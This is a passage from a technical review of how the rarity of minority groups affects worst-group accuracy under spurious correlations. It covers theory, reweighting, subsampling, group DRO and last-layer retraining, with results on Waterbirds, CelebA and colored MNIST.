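LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that, when the correlation is extremely strong, this suppression lasts for as long as the network would need to learn XOR without a spurious feature. By then, accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority as d grows. The proof requires the minority fraction m to shrink faster than 1/log d, because the spurious weights keep growing only while e^(−γ) is larger than m, and the proof follows γ until it reaches about log log d, where e^(−γ) is about 1/log d.

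The 1/log d condition describes what happens as d tends to infinity, so it doesn't give a critical fraction for a network with a particular number of inputs.

If the minority fraction stays constant as d grows, the spurious weights eventually overshoot their equilibrium and begin to shrink, which weakens the suppression. In simulations with 100 inputs and a large enough minority fraction, several neurons learned the XOR rule around step 500, while others kept the spurious feature. More neurons switched when the minority fraction was larger. LaBonte and Muthukumar call this evidence preliminary and have no proof for the whole network.

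They did solve an idealized version with one neuron. After the spurious weight reaches equilibrium, the core weight grows exponentially at rate R and overtakes it at time T:

$$R=2m(1-m)\log\frac{1-m}{m},\qquad T=\frac{1}{R}\log\frac{\sqrt{\gamma^*}}{s_0}$$

The starting size of the core weight is s₀, and time is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. Setting s₀ to 0.01 gives:

| Minority fraction | Equilibrium margin γ* | Growth rate R | Time T until the core feature overtakes |
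|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 20% | 1.4 | 0.44 | 11 |
| 10% | 2.2 | 0.40 | 13 |
| 5% | 2.9 | 0.28 | 18 |
| 1% | 4.6 | 0.091 | 59 |
| 0.1% | 6.9 | 0.014 | 404 |

The delay before the core feature overtakes the spurious one grows smoothly as minority examples become rarer. But an experiment that stopped every run at the same time could still find a threshold. If training stopped at time 20, the core feature would be ahead only at minority fractions above about 4%. Stopping at time 60 would lower that threshold to about 1%, so its location depends on the length of training as well as the data.

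The idealized formula is less reliable when the groups are nearly balanced. At a minority fraction of 50%, the spurious feature is useless and networks learn XOR easily, but the formula gives a growth rate of zero. This is because the calculation ties the neuron's output weight to its spurious weight, so removing the spurious feature switches off the whole neuron.

### Models with exact or near-exact solutions

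Models with normally distributed features lead more directly to accuracy. Suppose that each group has its own mean μ_g and all groups share a covariance matrix Σ. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) derives the error of a linear classifier with weights β on group g, which has label y:

$$\text{error}_g=\Phi\!\left(-\frac{y\,\beta^{\top}(\mu_g-\mathbb{E}[x])}{\sqrt{\beta^{\top}\Sigma\beta}}\right)$$

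The ratio inside Φ is the distance from the group's mean to the decision boundary, measured in standard deviations. If the weights and the overall mean change gradually with the minority fraction, this distance and the error do too.

The core feature from the memorization example, with noise variance 1, makes this concrete. If the spurious attribute is perfectly readable, Bayes' rule gives the ideal classifier, whose accuracy on minority examples is:

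$$A_{\text{minority}}(m)=\Phi\!\left(1-\frac{1}{2}\log\frac{1-m}{m}\right)$$

The resulting accuracy is 72% at a minority fraction of 30%, 46% at 10%, 32% at 5% and 10% at 1%. The step seen in two-colour MNIST disappears because the core feature is graded, so a clear bird can outweigh its background at a minority fraction where an ambiguous one can't. The memorizing model has almost the same accuracy as this ideal at 30%, but its accuracy falls much faster below 10%.

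Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis (2022), in *On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized*, studied a similar mixture with far more features than training examples. They proved a limit on worst-group accuracy for a family of losses that includes standard training with an exponential loss:

$$\text{WGA}\le\Phi\!\left(c\,R_+\sqrt{\frac{n}{d}}\left[\frac{m}{1-m}+\frac{R_-}{R_+}+\varepsilon\right]\right)$$

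The training set has n examples with d features each, and c is a constant. R₊ is the combined strength of the core and spurious features, R₋ is the core strength minus the spurious strength, and ε is an error term that shrinks as the features get stronger.

This limit also changes continuously with the minority fraction. How much the fraction matters depends on the relative strength of the features. If both are equally strong and ε is negligible, the bracket shrinks by a factor of five when the fraction drops from 5% to 1%. If the core feature is stronger by a tenth of the combined strength, the bracket shrinks by only 28%. Because this is an upper limit with an unspecified constant, it can't be fitted to the Waterbirds curve.

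In regression models, a smooth curve can look like a threshold. Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, measured reliance on the spurious feature by replacing the core part of an input with an unrelated one, for example swapping a boat for a truck but keeping the boat's blue background. Their measure C is the covariance between the model's output for this altered input and the original label. It is zero if the model ignores the background.

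They derived a formula for C in linear regression with a penalty on large weights, and they use a two-colour version of MNIST to illustrate its ingredients. With one number for the digit and one for the colour, the correlation between them is 1 − 2m, and the formula becomes:

$$C(m)=\frac{(1-2m)^2\,\tau}{\tau(2+\tau)+4m(1-m)}$$

The effective strength of the penalty is τ. The theorem itself assumes many features, so the numbers for this two-feature case only illustrate the shape:

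| Minority fraction | C when τ = 0.1 | C when τ = 0.01 |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.02 |
| 5% | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| 1% | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| 0% | 0.48 | 0.50 |

With the weaker penalty, about two thirds of the total change happens below a minority fraction of 1%. An experiment that measured only 10%, 5% and 0% would find almost no reliance on colour at the first two fractions and a great deal at 0%, even though the curve has no threshold. Half of the change happens below a fraction of roughly τ/2, so the steep part moves towards zero as the penalty weakens.

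With no penalty and more examples than features, C is zero on average at every minority fraction above zero. But large networks don't behave this way. Bombari and Mondelli proved that a very wide network with random, fixed first-layer weights acts like a regression with a positive penalty, even when its own penalty is zero. They also found that a trained two-layer network with almost no penalty relied substantially on the spurious feature.

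Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, solved a related regression for data from two groups, with a separate test error for each. Each group's share is a multiplying factor in a set of equations with only one positive solution, so the model has no other solution to jump to as the share changes. However, the groups can differ in noise and in the correct rule, so a group's share isn't always a minority fraction as defined for Waterbirds.

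### Telling a threshold from a steep curve

Individual examples can have sharp thresholds even when the accuracy curve is smooth. Fazla and Hashemi also analyzed a version in which the strength of each feature varies between examples, so each minority example has its own critical fraction. Suppose a typical example switches at 10% and spurious features are equally strong on average in the majority and minority. An example whose core feature is 20% stronger relative to its spurious feature then switches at 2%, and one whose core feature is 20% weaker switches at 18%.

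If A(m) is the share of minority test images that a network classifies correctly, and each image switches from wrong to right at its own fraction m_k, then:

$$A(m)=\Pr(m_k\le m)$$

The slope of the curve at a given fraction measures how many images switch between correct and incorrect near that fraction. The slope is gentle if images switch at widely different fractions, and the curve is a step if they switch at nearly the same one. Saving the predictions for each image at every fraction would show which images switch and whether each switches only once.

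Averaging over training runs can also hide a threshold. If every run jumped from 30% to 80% accuracy, but at a slightly different minority fraction, the average would rise smoothly. Near the middle of that rise, most runs would be close to either 30% or 80%, whereas most would be close to 55% if the change were gradual. Telling these cases apart requires the results of individual runs, or at least their spread, as well as the published averages.

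A rise in worst-group accuracy that gets steeper with more training data, at the same minority fractions, would favour a threshold. The ideal Gaussian curve keeps its slope even with unlimited data, because the examples themselves are ambiguous. The step in two-colour MNIST should sharpen as training sets grow, because random errors in the network's estimates shrink.

Experimenters can also test what causes the steep part of the curve by trying to shift it. If memorization is the cause, making the core feature noisier should shift it to higher minority fractions. If the cause is the delay in the XOR model, longer training should shift it to lower ones. A threshold in early learning speed may not affect final accuracy, so testing for it requires measurements from the first training steps.

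For Waterbirds, the most direct test would add minority fractions of 3.3%, 2.2% and 1.5%, which divide the gap between 5% and 1% into four equal steps on a logarithmic axis. If the decline is steady, accuracy would fall by about 6 points at each step, whereas a threshold could produce nearly all of the 22.6-point loss in a single step. If single runs vary with a standard deviation of 3.3 points, five runs per fraction would measure the change at each step with a standard error of 2.1 points, which is small enough to distinguish a 20-point loss from a 6-point loss.

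## How do reweighting, subsampling and group DRO change the curve?

All three methods give rare groups more influence on training. They tend to help most where standard training does worst, so they partly flatten the curve. On ten-colour MNIST, for example, group DRO helped most at the smallest minority fraction, but its accuracy still fell as minority images became rarer.

### Three objectives

Let L_g(θ) be the average training loss in group g for a network with parameters θ. Standard training minimizes the sum of these losses weighted by group size. The other methods change the sum:

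$$\begin{aligned}\text{Reweighting:}\quad&\min_\theta\ \sum_g L_g(\theta)\\ \text{Subsampling:}\quad&\min_\theta\ \sum_g L_g^{S}(\theta)\\ \text{Group DRO:}\quad&\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)\end{aligned}$$

To reweight, Sagawa and colleagues divided each example's loss by its group's share of the training set. Idrissi and colleagues kept the loss unchanged and sampled images from rare groups more often, so that each batch had equal numbers from every group on average. Either way, each image of a waterbird on land counts 19 times as much as one of a waterbird on water, and 62 times as much as one of a landbird on land.

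Subsampling computes the same sum on S, a random subset in which all groups are equally large. Group DRO keeps a weight for each group. After every step, it multiplies each weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's current loss, then rescales the weights to add up to one. The weights therefore depend on how difficult a group is rather than how large it is.

### The effective minority fraction

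If each minority example counts w times as much as a majority example, the minority's share of the total weight is:

$$m_{\text{eff}}=\frac{wm}{wm+1-m}$$

Giving minority examples a weight of 19 raises their effective fraction from 5% to 50%. The same weight raises a fraction of 1% to only 16%, and raises 30% to 89%, which reverses the correlation. At a minority fraction m, keeping the effective fraction at 50% requires a weight of (1 − m)/m, as in two-colour MNIST. This weight is 2.3 when m is 30% and 99 when m is 1%.

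With unlimited data and balanced group weights, the loss on a training set with a 5% minority is the same function of the model's parameters as the ordinary loss on a balanced set. An ideal learner would therefore reach the same worst-group accuracy at every minority fraction above zero.

### Why balanced curves still fall

Large weights make the result depend on a few examples. Statisticians measure this by the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted examples that would give about the same precision. For balanced weights it is 4nm(1 − m), where n is the number of training examples and m is the minority fraction. A training set of 4,795 images, the size of Waterbirds, has an effective sample size of about 911 at a minority fraction of 5% and about 190 at 1%.

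Idrissi and colleagues' best reweighted Waterbirds networks stopped training after three passes. If a pass draws as many images as the dataset holds, each of the 56 waterbirds on land appeared about 64 times, while a third of the landbirds on land never appeared. A network trained this often on the same images can lower its loss by memorizing details that other waterbirds lack.

*Removing Spurious Concepts from Neural Network Representations via Joint Subspace Estimation* (2023) gives results for group-weighted training on artificial data at five correlation strengths, with 100 runs at each. These results show how accuracy under group weighting falls as the correlation strengthens, but they can't be plotted on the same axis as the Waterbirds curve because the correlation parameter is not a minority fraction.

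| Correlation parameter | Mean accuracy of the lowest group | Mean WGA | Standard deviation between runs, most variable group |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 79.6 | 78.3 | 3.0 |
| 0.6 | 78.9 | 77.5 | 3.3 |
| 0.7 | 78.4 | 76.3 | 4.1 |
| 0.8 | 77.6 | 75.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.9 | 79.7 | 73.9 | 8.0 |

Worst-group accuracy fell by 4.4 points, but the lowest group mean was about the same at both ends. The two columns differ because worst-group accuracy averages the lowest group accuracy from each run, and the runs became much less consistent. Weighting kept the classifier roughly unbiased, and most of the loss came from variance between runs.

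Sagawa and colleagues varied the minority fraction under reweighting in their simulation with 3,000 examples. Worst-group error rose as the fraction fell, in both small and large models.

### Why weights can lose their effect

Noise isn't the only problem. For some classifiers, the weights stop mattering altogether if training continues long enough.

A linear classifier's weight vector can be written as c·u, where c is its length and u is a unit vector giving its direction. The margin of example i, γ_i = y_i(u·x_i), is positive if the classifier gets the example right. If the classifier can classify the training set perfectly, every margin can become positive. Increasing c then lowers the loss on every example, so without a penalty on large weights, c grows forever and only the direction u matters.

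For large c, the logistic loss on an example is close to e^(−cγ_i). If example i has weight a_i, the total loss is approximately:

$$\sum_i a_i\,e^{-c\gamma_i}=\sum_i \exp\!\left[-c\left(\gamma_i-\frac{\log a_i}{c}\right)\right]$$

A weight therefore acts like a reduction of log(a_i)/c in the margin. For a weight of 19, that reduction is 0.29 when c is 10 and 0.003 when c is 1,000. As c grows, the reduction vanishes, and the examples with the smallest margins dominate the sum, whatever their weights. The best direction is then the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible, which is the maximum-margin classifier. Weighted and unweighted training both converge to it.

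Group DRO has the same limit in this setting, because the largest of the four group losses is between a quarter of their sum and the whole sum, and the effect of a factor of four also vanishes as c grows.

But convergence is very slow, because the gradient shrinks along with the loss and c therefore grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps t. The effect of a weight a, relative to the smallest margin, is roughly log a/log t. For a weight of 19, that is 43% after 1,000 steps and still 21% after a million.

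The proof assumes fixed features, perfectly separable data and unlimited training without a penalty. Deep networks learn their features during training and stop after a finite number of steps, so the proof does not show that reweighting fails for them. It does suggest that reweighting needs regularization, which keeps a network from fitting its training data too closely, for example by penalizing large weights.

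Idrissi and colleagues tested this by comparing their best networks with the best they could train with a weak penalty and no early stopping. They averaged the scores over Waterbirds, CelebA and two text datasets.

| Method | WGA, regularization tuned | WGA, weak regularization |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard training | 73.5 | 64.1 |
| Reweighting | 78.4 | 66.4 |
| Group DRO | 80.5 | 70.2 |
| Subsampling | 78.8 | 77.3 |

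With weak regularization, reweighting's advantage over standard training shrank from 4.9 points to 2.3, while subsampling's grew from 5.3 to 13.2. The tuned settings fit the same explanation, since the best penalty for reweighting on Waterbirds was 1,000 times as strong as the best one for standard training.

### When discarding data helps

The maximum-margin classifier depends only on the training examples with the smallest margins, and reweighting can't change which examples those are. Subsampling avoids this problem because it removes examples from the training set.

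Sagawa and colleagues subsampled CelebA to balance its groups, which left 3.4% of the data. A large network trained on this subset had a worst-group error of 15.1% and an average error of 11.1%. The best reweighted network, a very small one trained on all the data, had a worst-group error of 25.6% and an average error of 11.3%. These two networks differ in size as well as method. Among networks large enough to fit the whole training set, reweighting gave worst-group errors above 60%, so subsampling lowered worst-group error by more than 40 points at a similar size.

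The memorization argument explains why so little data can be enough. Suppose the core feature predicts the wrong label in 16% of examples. On the full Waterbirds training set, a model that relied on the core feature would have to memorize about 760 images, compared with 240 for one that relied on the background. After subsampling to 224 images, the model that relied on the core feature would have to memorize only about 36, compared with 112 for the other, which favours the core feature.

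Chaudhuri and colleagues gave a geometric account in *Why does Throwing Away Data Improve Worst-Group Error?*, starting with two classes of unequal size. With a single feature, the maximum-margin boundary lies halfway between the most extreme examples of the two classes. If the feature is normally distributed, the larger class tends to have a more extreme example, which moves the boundary towards the rarer class. The largest of 3,498 draws is typically about 3.4 standard deviations above the mean, and the largest of 56 is about 2.1, so the boundary moves by about two thirds of a standard deviation.

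If the feature has a uniform distribution, both samples extend almost to the same endpoint of the distribution, so the decision boundary hardly moves. Discarding data then doesn't systematically help, and the classifier trained on all the data is sometimes better.

When the groups within each class differ in size, the decision boundary tilts rather than shifts. A theorem for data with normal-type tails gives a sufficient condition for subsampling to have a lower worst-group error than training on all the data as the sample grows. The majority groups' extreme examples must extend farther than the minority's by more than the distance that the spurious feature creates between group means. Training on all the data then converges to the classifier that would be best if the minority did not exist.

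Suppose that distance is one standard deviation and each majority group has 10,000 examples. Ignoring the theorem's correction terms, minority groups of up to about 300 examples (a fraction of 3%) meet the condition. The condition is only sufficient, so it does not imply a jump in accuracy at 3%.

In the accompanying experiment, refitting only the last layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy from 63% to 88% on Waterbirds and from 36% to 83% on CelebA. The distributions of the Waterbirds network's main features had visible tails and did not look uniform. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the tails caused the gain.

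### Losses that still work at zero training error

Another way to keep the weights from fading is to change the loss. Wang (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, blames the exponential tail of the usual loss rather than the size of the network. If the loss instead falls as a power of the margin, the weighted total is:

$$\sum_i a_i\,(c\gamma_i)^{-\alpha}=c^{-\alpha}\sum_i a_i\,\gamma_i^{-\alpha}$$

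The exponent α is a positive constant. The size c now factors out, so the weights affect the direction however large c becomes. Reweighted training achieved up to 9% better test accuracy with such a loss than with the standard cross-entropy loss.

The vector-scaling loss keeps the exponential tail but multiplies the margin itself. Behnia and colleagues write it as:

$$\ell=\omega_g\log\!\left(1+e^{-\Delta_g\,y f(x)+\iota_g}\right)$$

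Here f(x) is the classifier's output. The effect of the weight ω_g fades as before, and so does that of the additive term ι_g, because adding ι_g to the exponent is the same as multiplying the weight by e^(ι_g). The effect of the factor Δ_g persists. The recommended setting makes Δ_g proportional to the group's share, so at a minority fraction of 5% each minority example needs a margin 19 times as large as that of a majority example.

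For a linear model with normally distributed features, they proved that the worst-group error is then at most Φ(−cR₊/√d), where c is a constant, R₊ is the combined strength of the core and spurious features, and d is the number of features. This bound does not depend on the minority fraction.

The proof requires the core features to be at least as strong as the spurious ones, and d to exceed a constant multiple of n² log n. For the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, n² log n is about 195 million. The last layer of a ResNet-50 has only 2,048 features, so the theorem has little bearing on the networks in these experiments.

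### How much weight is best?

Equal total weight removes bias but increases variance, and the best compromise lies somewhere between standard training and full balance. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Importance Weighting in the Presence of Sub-population Shifts*, derived it for a linear regression on two groups with the same slopes but different baselines. If the test set has equal groups, the best effective fraction is approximately:

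$$m^*_{\text{eff}}=\frac{0.5+\eta\,m}{1+\eta},\qquad \eta=\frac{\sigma^2(d+1)}{n\,(a_1-a_0)^2\,m(1-m)}$$

The noise variance is σ², and a₁ − a₀ is the difference between the baselines. When η is small, the formula gives full balance as the best effective fraction. As minority examples become rarer, η grows and the best effective fraction moves back towards the actual fraction.

The values below come from their formulas with 5,000 examples, 20 features, a noise variance of 1 and baselines that differ by 1. Excess loss is the squared error on the balanced test set minus the lowest squared error that any single shared baseline could reach on that set.

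| Minority fraction | Balancing weight | Best weight | Excess loss, no weights | Excess loss, balanced | Excess loss, best weight |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 2.3 | 2.3 | 0.044 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| 10% | 9 | 8.4 | 0.164 | 0.012 | 0.011 |
| 5% | 19 | 16 | 0.207 | 0.022 | 0.021 |
| 1% | 99 | 54 | 0.244 | 0.106 | 0.076 |
| 0.5% | 199 | 75 | 0.249 | 0.211 | 0.116 |

When the minority fraction is 5%, balancing removes most of the excess loss, but at 0.5% it removes only 15%. The balanced curve bends at a much smaller fraction than the unweighted one, and choosing the best weight lowers the steep end of the balanced curve but doesn't flatten it. The model has no label-dependent correlation, so these numbers illustrate how variance adds to the loss and are not predictions of the Waterbirds curve.

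For real images, Holstege and colleagues found the weights iteratively. They refitted the last layer with one set of weights, measured the loss on held-out data, adjusted the weights to reduce that loss, and repeated.

| Method, last layer only | Waterbirds WGA, usual weights | Waterbirds WGA, optimized | CelebA WGA, usual weights | CelebA WGA, optimized |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Reweighting | 82.6 | 85.4 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
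| Subsampling | 81.9 | 85.5 | 87.6 | 83.3 |
| Group DRO | 84.3 | 88.5 | 85.3 | 89.7 |

Optimized weights improved worst-group accuracy in five of the six cases. The exception was subsampling on CelebA, partly because the weights for subsampling and reweighting were meant to improve average accuracy across groups rather than worst-group accuracy. That average stayed at 89%.

Holstege and colleagues also reduced the size of CelebA while keeping its group proportions the same. The gain for reweighting was largest with about 10% of the data, as expected from the variance argument. It declined at 5%, probably because the held-out set had become too small to choose good weights.

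### Where the methods stand at the usual fractions

Most results for Waterbirds and CelebA use the original datasets, where the minority fractions are 5% and 5.7% respectively. Idrissi and colleagues compared reweighting, subsampling and group DRO on both. *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* (2025) and the 2026 benchmark by Jo and colleagues report results for standard training and group DRO. These comparisons give only one point on each balancing method's curve per dataset, so they don't show how its worst-group accuracy changes with the minority fraction.

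| Source | Dataset | Standard | Reweighting | Subsampling | Group DRO |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Idrissi and colleagues | Waterbirds | 85.5 ± 1.0 | 87.6 ± 1.6 | 89.1 ± 1.1 | 87.1 ± 3.4 |
| *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* | Waterbirds | 74.9 ± 2.4 | – | – | 91.4 ± 1.1 |
| Jo and colleagues | Waterbirds | 62.6 ± 0.3 | – | – | 90.6 ± 0.2 |
| Idrissi and colleagues | CelebA | 79.7 ± 3.7 | 84.3 ± 1.8 | 85.6 ± 2.3 | 86.9 ± 1.1 |
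| *Group-robust Sample Reweighting for Subpopulation Shifts via Influence Functions* | CelebA | 46.9 ± 2.8 | – | – | 88.9 ± 2.3 |
| Jo and colleagues | CelebA | 47.7 ± 2.1 | – | – | 89.3 ± 1.3 |

Group DRO scores between 87% and 91% on Waterbirds in all three sources, while scores for standard training vary by 23 points. The apparent benefit of group DRO therefore ranges from 2 to 28 points, depending mostly on how well the researchers tuned the baseline. Idrissi and colleagues tried 50 settings for each method and chose the best by worst-group accuracy on validation data, so even standard training benefited somewhat from group labels. Choosing by average accuracy instead lowered worst-group accuracy over the four datasets by 15.6 points for standard training and 17.2 points for reweighting.

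The three balancing methods were statistically indistinguishable on Waterbirds and CelebA. Group DRO was clearly better only on MultiNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, with 78.0% against 69.6% for reweighting and 68.9% for subsampling. The misleading cue in MultiNLI, a negation word, appears in only a small part of the data. Idrissi and colleagues suggest that full balancing is too coarse a correction for such a mild correlation, whereas group DRO can adjust its weights.

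The newest method in the comparison, from Jo and colleagues, gives each training image its own weight, which is larger if the image's features resemble those of minority images in a small validation set. Without any group labels for the training images, it reached about the same worst-group accuracy as group DRO, with 90.9% on Waterbirds and 90.4% on CelebA. On two-colour MNIST, where the ceiling is 75%, it reached 72.5%, compared with 73.1% for group DRO and 3.4% for standard training.

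The average weights for each group imply an effective minority fraction of about 36% on Waterbirds and 24% among blond people on CelebA, so good results at the usual fractions evidently do not require an effective fraction of 50%.

Wrong labels are a bigger problem for group DRO. When Jo and colleagues flipped 10% of the Waterbirds training labels at random, group DRO's worst-group accuracy fell from 90.6% to 72.9%, while their own method's fell only to 89.4%. Small groups are especially vulnerable. If the flipped labels also determine the groups, about 350 mislabeled landbirds join the 50 remaining waterbirds on land, and group DRO then concentrates on a group in which seven of every eight labels are wrong.

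## Does the minority fraction change what the network learns or only its last layer?

In pretrained networks, the minority fraction mostly affects the last layer. A network trained on Waterbirds without minority images still recognizes birds well on a plain background, and refitting its last layer on a small balanced set raises its worst-group accuracy from 30% to 83%. The earlier layers may also be slightly worse. Networks trained from random weights can fail to learn a difficult core feature without minority examples.

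### How last-layer retraining works

In a classifier such as ResNet-50, the layers before the last turn an image x into 2,048 numbers, called its features φ(x). The last layer scores each class with a weighted sum of these features. A network may misclassify a waterbird on land because the features contain too little information about the bird, or because the last layer gives the background too much weight.

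*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* introduced *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), which can tell these explanations apart. It begins with standard training on the imbalanced data. It then freezes the features, discards the last layer and fits a new one on a held-out set B in which all groups are the same size:

$$\min_{w,b}\ \frac{1}{|B|}\sum_{(x,y)\in B}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y\,(w\cdot\varphi(x)+b)}\right)+\lambda\,\|w\|_1$$

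The label y is +1 or −1, w and b are the new layer's weights and offset, and λ sets the strength of a penalty that pushes the weights of unhelpful features to zero. The penalty matters because B is small. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images each, so a balanced subset has only 532 images to fit 2,048 weights. To use more of the data, the procedure repeats the fit on ten random balanced subsets and averages the weights.

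The new layer can only recombine existing features, so any accuracy it gains must come from information the frozen network already represented. DFR raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9% on Waterbirds and from 46.9% to 88.3% on CelebA. These results are close to group DRO's, which needs group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy, weighted by training proportions, fell by about 4 points on both datasets, because the spurious feature helps classify most images under that weighting.

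### Recognizing birds without the scenery

To test the features more directly, the same researchers trained networks on Waterbirds at three minority fractions, then evaluated them on the usual images and on the same birds against a plain grey background.

| Minority fraction in training | WGA, usual test images | WGA, birds on grey |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 50% | 91.9 | 94.7 |
| 5% | 73.8 | 93.7 |
| 0% | 38.4 | 94.0 |

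Worst-group accuracy fell by 53.5 points on the usual images but by no more than 1 point on images with grey backgrounds. A network trained only on birds against grey backgrounds scored 95.5%, so training with misleading backgrounds had barely reduced a network's ability to recognize birds.

The result was similar when the researchers trained networks to classify the background, with the bird as the spurious feature. Worst-group accuracy fell from 93.2% to 36.1% on the usual images, but only from 93.6% to 92.7% on backgrounds without birds. A preference for backgrounds over birds therefore does not fully explain the problem on Waterbirds.

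A network's score for a full image was also close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and the background alone. When scores add this way, a strong background can outweigh a correctly recognized bird. A new last layer can correct this by changing the weights.

### Retraining after six different minority fractions

Ghaznavi and colleagues applied DFR to the six versions of each dataset that they had used for standard training.

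| Minority fraction, network training | Minority fraction, retraining pool | Waterbirds WGA, standard | Waterbirds WGA, DFR | CelebA WGA, standard | CelebA WGA, DFR |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 30% | 30% | 84.42 | 91.59 | 62.22 | 74.45 |
| 20% | 20% | 83.42 | 87.32 | 62.22 | 77.44 |
| 10% | 10% | 76.36 | 88.43 | 61.11 | 77.22 |
| 5% | 5% | 71.31 | 88.79 | 57.22 | 76.11 |
| 1% | 5% | 48.74 | 83.80 | 45.56 | 80.56 |
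| 0% | 5% | 30.33 | 83.33 | 40.00 | 74.44 |

DFR can't balance groups that have no images, so the retraining pool had a 5% minority even when the network's own training set had 1% or none. In the last row, therefore, the network was first trained without minority images, but its last layer was then retrained with them.

The pool probably contained very few minority images. It was about a quarter the size of the training set, or about 430 images for the last Waterbirds row, including 22 from the minority. A balanced subset would then have about 11 images per group, yet retraining raised worst-group accuracy by 53 points.

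The bottom three rows are the most informative because the pool stays nearly the same while the network's training data changes. When the minority fraction fell from 5% to 0%, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds dropped 41.0 points with standard training and 5.5 points after DFR. On CelebA, it dropped 17.2 points with standard training and 1.7 points after DFR, where 1.7 points is three men out of 180. The 5.5-point drop could reflect slightly worse features, but single runs on Waterbirds can differ by that much.

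Above 5%, the number of minority images available for retraining also changes. The Waterbirds pool at 30% would have about 90 images in each minority group, eight times as many as at 5%. That could explain why DFR did best at 30%, even if the features were no better.

DFR also doesn't always find the best last layer for a set of features. Ghaznavi and colleagues' own method needs no group labels for retraining. It treats held-out images that the network gets badly wrong as minority examples, and balances them against images the network classifies easily. When the network's training data contained no minority images, the method reached 86.3% on Waterbirds and 82.8% on CelebA. The CelebA features therefore contained considerably more usable information than DFR's score of 74.4% suggests.

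### Learned features or leftover ones?

All these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which includes many kinds of bird. Their ability to recognize birds may have come from that pretraining rather than from training on Waterbirds. The DFR results show that the networks' features contain information about bird type, but not where that information came from.

The 2022 DFR paper studied this question with Dominoes, a dataset of images made of two stacked pictures. The top picture is a handwritten 0 or 1, an easy spurious feature. The bottom picture is the core feature and comes from a harder pair of classes, such as 7 and 9, coats and dresses, or cars and trucks. The researchers trained small networks from random weights at minority fractions of 5%, 1% and 0%, then refitted the last layer on balanced data.

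When the minority fraction was 0%, worst-group accuracy before refitting was 0% for all three pairs. Refitting raised it to about 99% for the digits and to a high level for the clothes, but not for the cars and trucks. At minority fractions of 1% and 5%, refitting brought all three close to the accuracy of networks trained without the top picture.

A network can reach high accuracy after refitting even if training didn't teach it the core feature, because generic features can be useful for a new task. To test this, a network was trained only on the top pictures, and its last layer was then refitted to classify the bottom ones. It reached 92.5% accuracy on the digits, 92.1% on the clothes and 61.4% on the vehicles.

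With no minority examples, the networks trained on both pictures clearly beat this baseline only on the digits. On clothes and vehicles, they may have learned nothing about the core feature beyond what general-purpose features provide. At minority fractions of 1% and 5%, they beat the baseline on all three pairs, so a small minority was enough for networks to learn the core feature without pretraining.

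Colored MNIST gave a similar result. On the five-class version, refitting a small network's last layer brought accuracy close to the best achievable, even where worst-group accuracy had been 0%. A network can therefore learn a usable representation of shape and still misclassify every example in its worst group.

Refitting the last layer has limits when the features strongly favour the wrong cue. Networks trained on ImageNet tend to classify objects by texture. When texture and shape conflicted, an ordinary ResNet-50 classified by shape 21.4% of the time. Refitting its last layer on images with altered textures raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%.

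### Varying only the retraining set

The experiments so far changed the data used to learn the features. In 2023, LaBonte and colleagues instead trained networks on the original datasets and varied only the data used to train the last layer. This produced a second dose-response curve, with the features held fixed.

They began with a group-balanced retraining set and replaced some of the worst-group images with images from the other group in the same class. On CelebA, the balanced set had 92 images per group. At "25% of worst-group data", it had 23 blond men and 161 blond women, and the two non-blond groups were unchanged. The minority fraction among blond people was therefore 12.5%, because 100% in this notation means equal groups. On Waterbirds, they varied both minority groups.

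| Share of worst-group data kept | Minority fraction | Blond men, approximate | Waterbirds WGA | CelebA WGA |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 50% | 92 | 90.4 ± 0.9 | 88.7 ± 0.7 |
| 75% | 37.5% | 69 | 86.5 ± 2.1 | 87.0 ± 2.5 |
| 50% | 25% | 46 | 83.2 ± 3.7 | 83.7 ± 2.8 |
| 25% | 12.5% | 23 | 73.6 ± 4.2 | 78.2 ± 1.7 |
| 12.5% | 6.3% | 12 | 63.1 ± 6.3 | 72.0 ± 2.8 |
| 5% | 2.5% | 5 | 53.5 ± 6.0 | 62.8 ± 3.9 |
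| 2.5% | 1.3% | 2 | 53.5 ± 4.4 | 61.1 ± 2.9 |

When only the last layer is trained, on fixed features, each halving of the minority fraction from 50% to 6.3% lowers worst-group accuracy by 7 to 11 points on Waterbirds and 5 to 6 on CelebA, with no sudden drop. Under standard training, accuracy on Waterbirds falls at a similar rate between 20% and 1%. Training only the last layer can thus produce the same kind of gradual decline as training the whole network, although here too the number of minority images falls along with their fraction.

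At the lowest Waterbirds level, the retraining set was so small that it had no minority images. Although the features came from training with a 5% minority, worst-group accuracy was 53.5%, well below the 72.4% of the same kind of network before retraining. Ghaznavi and colleagues' bottom row shows nearly the opposite case, where the features were trained without minority images and the last layer on balanced data, and worst-group accuracy was 83.3%.

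LaBonte and colleagues state that the first 25% of worst-group data produced 67% of the total gain over standard training, averaged over four datasets. However, their detailed results show an average of only 56% of the gain with 25% of the data, and 67% with 37.5%. Two of the four datasets, MultiNLI and CivilComments (online comments labelled as toxic or not), consist of text.

The average also combines datasets with very different curves. The first 25% accounted for 7% of the gain on Waterbirds, 77% on CelebA, 95% on CivilComments and 44% on MultiNLI, where the total gain was less than one point.

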